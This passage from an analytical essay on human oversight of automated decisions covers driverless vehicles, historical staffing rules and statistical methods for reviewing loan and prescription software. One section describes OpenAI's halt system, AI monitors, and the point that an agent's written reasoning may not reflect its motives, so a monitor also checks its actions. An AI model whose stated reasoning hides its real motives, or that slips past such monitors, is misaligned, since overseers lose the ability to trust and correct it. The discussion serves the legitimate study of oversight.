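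The benchmarks cover human drivers in general in the areas where Waymo operates, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance data allows a separate comparison with newer cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks*. Compared with newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

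Waymo employees wrote the crash-rate papers, and no outside team has replicated them. Outsiders can't easily check them against official data, because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. The record is also too short to compare deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about two deaths in 170 million miles, and chance could easily make that none or four. But the gap in injury rates is wide enough to be hard to explain away, so there would be little safety reason to require a safety driver in every Waymo.

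Heavy trucks pose a different problem from cars. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car. At 65 miles an hour it carries more than 90 times the energy of a car at 30, and it needs a much longer distance to stop. Waymo's published comparisons come from city streets, while trucks spend most of their time on fast roads. Aurora and Kodiak also use their own software, so Waymo's success shows only that driverless operation is possible.

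A driverless truck should also be compared with the professional driver it would replace, who is licensed, has limits on her hours and is probably safer than the average motorist. Her job includes tasks done while the truck is stopped, such as checking the load and putting out warning triangles after a breakdown. The BUILD bill would let trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of triangles, but her other tasks need substitutes too.

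### Cruise and the problem of trust

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. A driverless Cruise car then ran over her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. A person at the wheel might not have avoided the collision, but would probably have known not to drive on.

Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first collision, without showing or mentioning the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. The company later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

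Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who believes in the potential of automated driving, thinks this kind of dishonesty matters more than any one crash. Establishing a system's safety directly takes millions of miles of driving, so regulators have to predict it from something else. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a letter to three senators, Smith (2026) argues that the best available proxy is whether the company can be trusted. A self-certified safety case is worth little if the manufacturer hides bad results.

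Smith also criticises Waymo. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic signals in part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for help that remote staff could not keep up and the cars added to gridlock. A federal advisory committee had warned of this problem a year earlier. Requests to remote staff queue up as they do for any other group of reviewers, and staffing that is sufficient on an ordinary day falls short when every car needs help at once. A safety driver in each car would have prevented the jam, but Waymo would have had to pay thousands of drivers even on days when they weren't needed.

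Peters and colleagues report that the House bill would have a committee recommend limits on how many trucks one remote person may be responsible for. A limit that is safe in normal traffic may be too high in an earthquake, so the committee would have to decide which emergencies to staff for.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how rules can win support from two groups with little else in common. Baptists wanted bans on alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support made the bans respectable. Bootleggers wanted the bans too, because they sold alcohol illegally and made more money without lawful competitors.

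In the campaign for driver mandates, people worried about heavy trucks on icy roads are the Baptists and the Teamsters are the bootleggers, though the union openly argues for both safety and jobs. The sponsor of Alaska's bill also gave both reasons, the Juneau Independent reports. The bootlegger label is a little unfair to people who may lose a lawful living. Protecting their jobs is a legitimate aim, and one of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop. But a legislature with that aim should compare the mandate with other ways to help drivers, such as the retraining grants in the BUILD bill, and calling the mandate a safety measure lets it skip that comparison.

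Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act form a similar coalition. The Baptists are people who expect driverless vehicles to prevent many of the roughly 37,000 American crash deaths each year. Reason, a libertarian magazine that on balance prefers that bill, names the bootleggers as Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and Uber, which would gain from certifying themselves and from earning revenue while still testing. It also notes that the Stay in Your Lane Act would affect Waymo little, because Waymo already keeps its cars to mapped areas, but would constrain Tesla, whose driver-assistance system works on any road. The magazine found no evidence that anyone designed the act to have that effect.

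The industry says driverless trucks will ease a shortage of drivers, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026), while the union predicts mass redundancies. Both could be right at different times, if driverless trucks first take the long routes that companies struggle to staff and later the ones drivers want to keep.

Yandle's account explains who supports a rule, but it can't show whether the rule is good, since a union or a company can be right about a truck's safety even when it stands to gain. It does suggest giving extra weight to witnesses with less to gain, such as Colorado's state patrol and transport department, which both opposed the mandate.

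### Why lifts kept their operators

People who oppose driver mandates often bring up the lift operator, who supposedly kept his job for half a century after lifts could run without him. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) includes lifts among the technologies that provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation. In the popular version, passengers refused to ride alone until a strike by New York's operators in September 1945 made building owners lose patience. Others blame the unions for the delay.

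Both stories assume that the automatic lift was ready. Push-button lifts had existed since the 1890s, but the early ones answered one call at a time and did not register others until they had finished. That was adequate for a house or a small block of flats but unworkable for an office tower during the morning rush. In a tower, the operator controlled the speed, stopped the car level with the floor, worked the doors and followed a dispatcher's instructions about where to go. Engineers automated these jobs one by one. In 1950 Otis, the largest American lift maker, installed a system in Dallas that could run the lifts in a busy office building without operators, and operators disappeared over roughly the next two decades.

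The timing suggests that technical limits kept most lift operators in their jobs before 1950. Manufacturers did advertise to calm distrust, and union contracts and local safety codes protected some jobs afterwards. But the evidence that distrust was the main cause is mostly anecdotal, and the lift is a poor example of a law that delayed the use of a finished technology.

### Steamboats, where the weak rule failed

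American steamboats are a better example for people who want strict rules. An official count for 1816 to 1848 listed 233 boiler explosions and 2,563 deaths. Owners pushed for speed, and engineers sometimes held down the safety valve to get it.

Congress first intervened in 1838, when it required steamboat owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" and have their boilers inspected. If a boiler exploded, the courts would presume negligence. But explosions continued under the law, which set no test for an engineer's skill and no standard for a sound boiler, and which had the owner pay the inspector's fee.

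An Act of 1852 required federal inspectors to test boilers with pressurized water, set a maximum steam pressure, and examine and license engineers and pilots. Fatal explosions on passenger boats became less common, but the law didn't cover freight boats, tugs or ferries, and people didn't always obey it. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was licensed to carry 376 people, was carrying more than 2,000 and had a hastily patched boiler when it blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 of those aboard. In 1871 Congress extended inspection and licensing to nearly all steam vessels and put a single official in charge of the inspectors.

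This history counts against Dickinson's argument that general law, such as the right to sue for harm, can usually handle a new technology without special statutes. People could sue steamboat owners throughout the deadliest decades, and after 1838 the law presumed the owner was at fault. Bringing the deaths down took a technical standard and inspectors with the power to enforce it.

The steamboat engineer also differed from a safety monitor in a self-driving truck. He could check the water level and pressure for himself, and he worked the machinery all day, so he didn't have to switch from watching to taking control. Congress required boiler tests as well as licensed engineers, and never treated an engineer's presence as a substitute for a sound boiler.

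### How the airliner lost its third crew member

Large airliners once carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure from a separate panel. From 1948, American rules required one on four-engined aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds, although weight was only a rough guide to the cockpit workload. In the 1960s, Douglas kept the first version of its DC-9 jet just under that limit so that two pilots could fly it without an engineer.

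Regulators then dropped the weight limit and began to set crew size by the workload on each type of aircraft. The main pilots' union still wanted three crew members in the cockpit of every new jet, and some airlines carried a third pilot, who had little to do, on the two-pilot Boeing 737. In 1981 a presidential task force examined cockpit workload and the safety record of jets already flying with two pilots. It concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member on the new generation of airliners, and the union accepted the result.

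EASA reached the opposite answer when it applied the same test to letting one pilot fly the cruise alone, because nobody could yet show that this was as safe as having two. Automation had taken over most of the flight engineer's panel by 1981, but two pilots remained to check each other. Leaving one pilot alone would remove that check.

### Which rules aged badly

The flight engineer rule became a nuisance while it was based on aircraft weight, but stopped being one once it was based on workload. The Locomotives Act had a similar defect, since it required a crew of at least three however light the vehicle or empty the road. A staffing requirement based on the work can lapse when a machine takes over that work, but reducing a fixed crew size requires winning a political fight, and the workers whose jobs are at risk have a reason to resist.

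Who judges the evidence matters as much as the rule's wording. In 1838 steamboat owners paid the people who inspected their boilers, and under the SELF DRIVE Act manufacturers would certify their own software. A mandate that only a legislature can lift has the opposite weakness, because people whose jobs depend on it will lobby to keep it. The 1981 task force worked partly because both sides had agreed in advance to respect its answer.

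These few cases are the ones people remember, so they can't show how often staffing rules go wrong. They do suggest that a defensible driver mandate for trucks would set a crash rate at which a driver is no longer required. Fatal crashes are too rare to be a practical measure. At the human rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, driverless trucks would need to travel about 200 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that they were safer. Crashes that injure someone are more than 20 times as common, so about nine million miles without one would support the same conclusion for injuries. The real figure would be higher because other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect truck, but a working fleet of 100 trucks could pass nine million miles within a year.

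## Ways to use human judgement on fewer decisions

A bank can have its loan officers check some files and leave the rest to the software. It can also have them audit decisions after they take effect, hear appeals, or help decide whether the bank should use the software at all. All of these take far less time than the 500 hours a day the officers would need to review 10,000 files, but each lets different mistakes through.

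### Sending only the doubtful files to a person

Under review by exception, a bank can send the officer only the files to which the software gives a low confidence score. Suppose the software is 95% accurate and 300 of its 500 errors are among the 1,000 files with the lowest scores. If the officer again corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations she sees and wrongly overrides 3% of the right ones, she removes 90 errors and adds 21.

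| Files reviewed | Staff hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 50 | 431 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 635 |

The whole improvement over full review comes from the 9,000 files she doesn't review. The software gets almost 98% of those right, so by reviewing them she would have corrected 60 errors and added 264.

The bank also has to decide how doubtful a file must be before she sees it. Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about the file, *c* her catch rate, *w* her wrong-override rate, *M* the harm from a missed error, *K* the harm from a wrong override and *T* the cost of her time. Sending her the file is worthwhile if

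*p* × *c* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *K* + *T*

If either kind of mistake costs £1,000 and three minutes of her time cost £1, she should see every file with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs £50, the threshold rises to about 15%.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a simpler version of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. Under his rule, a machine declines to answer when its chance of being right falls below a threshold, regardless of who handles the case next. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which developers also train the software on past human decisions. The software then estimates both its own chance of being right about a file and the officer's. It keeps the file if its chance is 70% and the officer's is 60%, but passes it on if its chance is 90% and the officer's is 97%. Training the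 software this way requires many files with both an officer's decision and a known outcome, and a lender has no known outcomes for the people it refused. A new officer may also have different strengths from the one whose decisions trained the software.

Neither method catches errors to which the software gives a high confidence score. In the example, 200 of the 500 errors never reach the officer. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were often overconfident: answers rated 90% certain were right less than 90% of the time. Developers can correct much of this by adjusting the scores against fresh data, but the correction may fail when conditions change. A high score also means little if the input is wrong. Software that has misread an income of £52,000 as £5,200 may give a score near 100% to the conclusion that the applicant can't afford the loan. Neither method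 would have caught Robodebt's errors, because its averaging rule was simple arithmetic and never produced a doubtful case.

Confident errors can also fall mostly on one group. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that letting a model decline its least certain cases raised its average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. Sometimes the remaining decisions became less accurate for the group that already had the lowest accuracy.

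Concentrating the errors may make the officer better at finding them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. But files that are hard for the software may also be hard for her. If she still catches 30% of the errors but wrongly overrides more than about 13% of the correct recommendations in the doubtful pile, she adds more mistakes than she removes.

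In 1878 George Sclater-Booth rejected a similar plan for traction engines because nobody could say when a third crew member would be needed. A confidence score overcomes this objection by indicating when a person is needed, but it comes from the AI that the person is supposed to check.

### Auditing files at random

A random audit can find errors the model made with high confidence, because the auditor picks files regardless of their confidence score. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, the chance that *n* random files include at least one example is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 299 files. Reviewing them takes about 15 hours at three minutes each. The number of files needed hardly changes whether the bank makes ten thousand decisions or ten million, so as automation grows, an audit takes a smaller fraction of the time that full review would.

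That calculation assumes the auditor recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she notices it only 30% of the time, she needs to check 998 files. She should therefore work out each answer from the original documents before looking at the software's answer, though this will take longer than three minutes.

Software that already makes ordinary mistakes is harder to audit. At 95% accuracy, a sample of 299 files will contain about 15 errors, so three more won't stand out. The bank would need about 3,100 files to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate has risen from 5% to 6%, while accepting a false alarm in one audit out of 20. It can do better by recording the cause of each error. If the software averaged three applicants' incomes in the same wrong way, that would point to a fault, even if the total number of errors looked normal.

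Auditors can also find faults in fewer files by sampling groups they suspect are affected. Suppose the fault wrongly refuses half of all seasonal workers, who make up 2% of applicants. An auditor who samples five seasonal workers' files has a better than 95% chance of finding it. But she has to suspect that group first, so a bank also needs to sample from all applicants.

The audit has to be frequent enough to limit the damage. At 10,000 decisions a day, a fault that affects 1% of them causes 100 errors daily. An auditor who reads 30 random files a day needs ten days for a 95% chance of finding the fault, by which time it may have caused 1,000 errors. Reading refused files also cannot show which applicants would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses.

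### Stopping the system automatically

When a fault does damage within minutes, an audit comes too late and the organisation needs a way to stop the system at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It is part of how the company tries to contain and monitor its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and it also stops that output if the halt system itself fails. OpenAI had a reason to want this, as *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop.

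The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a rule triggers an intervention. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes AI monitors meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, after which the run stops if staff haven't cleared the alert. Most of the delay could therefore come before the halt order. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss in 2012, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million and half an hour about $300 million.

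Stopping by default also limits the harm from inattention. If the software halts unless an officer clears the alert, her inattention only causes a delay, whereas a fault would continue if she had to press a button to halt the software. A tired reviewer may still start clearing alerts without reading them, as programmers did with permission prompts, so false alarms have to be rare.

Making false alarms rare means ignoring small changes. Suppose a bank's software handles 1,250 applications an hour and normally refuses 30%, or 375. Chance moves that figure by about 16 in a typical hour. If the bank halts the software at 424 refusals in an hour, chance alone will trigger the halt about once in 90 working days. A fault that made the software refuse everyone would trigger it after about 20 minutes. A fault that added 12 or 13 wrongful refusals an hour would seldom trigger it, so the bank would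 have to find such a fault through audits.

### Letting people appeal afterwards

An appeal brings in the applicant, who knows the case and has a reason to look for the mistake. Suppose the software refuses 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants and one in 20 of those refused appeals. If the officer spends 20 minutes on each of the 150 appeals, they take 50 hours, the same as reviewing the 1,000 least certain files. She has more time for each file and may receive evidence that the software never had.

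But she sees few of the mistakes. If 300 of the refusals are wrong, and wrongly refused applicants are twice as likely to appeal as those rightly refused, she sees only about 27 of the 300. She sees none of the 200 loans that the bank should have refused, because nobody appeals against an approval.

Health insurance shows a similar pattern. The American health research organisation KFF found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of denied treatment requests in 2023, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80% of the denials they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all denials. But if even one in eight of the unappealed denials was wrong, more wrongful denials went unappealed than were corrected on appeal.

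Appealing takes time, confidence and an understanding of the refusal letter, which people who are ill or read poorly may lack. An organisation that uses appeals to find faults will therefore be slower to notice the faults that mainly affect these people. If one group appeals 20% of wrongful refusals and another appeals 2%, the same fault will look ten times rarer in the second group.

Whether an appeal can undo the harm of a wrong decision depends on what the person lost while waiting. A bank can still grant a loan a month late, though the house the applicant wanted may have been sold by then. Three weeks spent in jail can't be given back. When an agency wants to take away something a person already has, such as a welfare payment, it can wait until the appeal is over, as the Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The same approach doesn't help a patient who has been refused an operation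 she needs, because waiting harms her. Decisions like hers need either a check before the refusal or an appeal that takes hours.

### Using a second AI as the reviewer

A second AI model can check every file in seconds. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a modest addition compared with hiring 83 loan officers.

The main weakness is that models make some of the same mistakes, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If their errors were unrelated, two models that were each 95% accurate would both be wrong on about 25 files in 10,000, but the real overlap is larger. In a 2025 study of many language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more closely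 related errors, even when different companies had made them.

A bank can still use the second model to choose which files its officer reviews. Suppose each model makes 500 errors and 200 of them are the same. The officer reviews only the 600 files on which the models disagree, so she never sees the 200 shared errors. The first model is wrong on half of the files she reviews. At her usual rates, she corrects 90 of its errors and adds nine, leaving 419 errors after 30 hours of work. That is slightly better than choosing files by confidence score, and quicker.

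Giving the second model different evidence may reduce the overlap in the two models' errors more than buying the second model from a different company. If both models rely on the same misread payslip, both will probably refuse the loan. A model that checks the applicant's bank statements instead could catch the mistake, much as ground radar gave Petrov a reason to doubt the satellites.

A model reviewing an agent's work may rely on the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, The Next Web reports. The reviewing model should therefore also check which files the agent changed and which commands it ran.

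A second model also can't serve every purpose of a human decision. The applicant still has nobody to talk to, and a refusal that two programs agreed on is still "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Loosening the check as evidence builds up

An organisation can begin with a human decision on every case and relax the requirement if the system does well. Utah is trying this with acne treatment. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks a sample each week (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing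 acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. The table is based on a physician who recognises every harmful prescription.

| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | about 300 |
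| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | about 30,000 |

Even if the physicians found no harmful prescriptions in 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000 patients. Checking a prescription also can't reveal everything that goes wrong. A physician can notice that the software has recommended a retinoid cream to a pregnant patient, which doctors advise against, but can't tell that someone will have a severe allergic reaction next week. Finding such reactions requires contacting patients later.

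This gap is easier to accept because the pilot covers only a short list of skin treatments. Their worst likely outcomes are much less serious than those of blood thinners, so the state can tolerate more uncertainty about how often they happen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars the company, Nolla, from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's output. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement waives the relevant law. Liability gives Nolla a reason to look for problems that the samples would miss, though a patient can sue only if she realises that the prescription caused the harm. The agreement also provides for outside auditors to receive de-identified data.

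Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, involves riskier decisions. Its software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications. Sources differ on how physicians review the renewals. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the software refers complex cases to clinicians. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%.

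If 250 patients were spread evenly over 191 drugs, there would be only one or two per drug, too few to learn anything about mistakes with a particular medicine. Checking 250 renewals in each class instead would give physicians a fair chance of noticing a mistake that affects 1% of that class. If they then checked 10% of renewals, a new mistake in 1% of renewals would typically affect about 30 patients before the physicians had a 95% chance of seeing it.

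Treating a fixed number of patients is a poor reason by itself to relax a check, because a system can reach its 500th patient after making 50 mistakes or none. A state could instead require, for example, 300 consecutive prescriptions that independent doctors judge correct, and bring back prior approval if the weekly samples show more mistakes. It would also need to restart the count after a major software update, because the earlier results describe a different system.

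### Deciding on the tool before the cases

Green would concentrate human judgement on the decision to adopt a tool. His "institutional oversight" has two stages. First, a government agency must explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or can't be trusted, the agency may not use it, even with a person reviewing the results. If the agency plans to rely on human review, it must provide evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency must publish this justification, and it can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

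This is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call "human-in-command", where people decide how a system works at a high level. It requires a lot of human attention once, rather than a little each time someone approves a case.

Green's requirement would have forced Australia's Department of Human Services to defend income averaging in public before it sent the first Robodebt letter. Even if the department had left out the legal problem, as it did in its proposal to Cabinet, welfare lawyers could have pointed it out.

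Testing the human check doesn't have to be very expensive. An agency could give officials 1,000 files that the software judged correctly and 200 that it got wrong, and measure how often they overrode each kind. At three minutes a file, this would take 60 hours. It would be harder to establish which judgements were correct, especially in child protection, where experts may disagree about whether a family needed an investigation. An agency also couldn't safely rely on another agency's result. The call workers in Allegheny County spotted faulty scores partly because they could look up a family's history, which staff elsewhere might not be able to do.

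Public approval also has weaknesses. Few residents will read a statistical report, so vendors, unions and campaign groups may dominate the debate. A tool can get worse after the public has approved it, so the agency would still need to audit it. Approval also takes time, and the delay leads to more errors if the tool would be more accurate than officials are now. The justification should therefore include the present system's error rate, so that the public can see how delay would affect people.

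Green wrote the proposal for governments, and it is harder to apply to banks. Voters have a claim to approve what a welfare office does in their name, but lenders compete and would resist publishing how their software works. A regulator could review a bank's evidence in confidence, though applicants would then have to trust the regulator.

### Questions for a rule-maker

Someone deciding whether to require, keep or drop a human decision could begin with these questions:

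1. What is the person there to do, and how will anyone check that she does it?
2. What will she be able to change? A law that asks only for "human involvement" leaves this open.
3. What will she know that the system doesn't? If the answer is nothing, her time is probably better spent on audits.
4. In which cases are her overrides right more often than wrong? The requirement could apply to those cases alone.
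5. How long can the decision wait, and can anyone undo it? A fast decision needs limits set in advance, and an irreversible one needs a check before it takes effect.
6. Who will find the mistakes that nobody reports? A rule-maker who drops the human decision has to give this job to someone, with the time and the data to do it.
7. How often does the present arrangement go wrong? People should meet the same test as the software that might replace them.
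8. What result would loosen the rule, what result would tighten it again, and who will judge the evidence? That person should not be selling the system or depend on the rule for a job.
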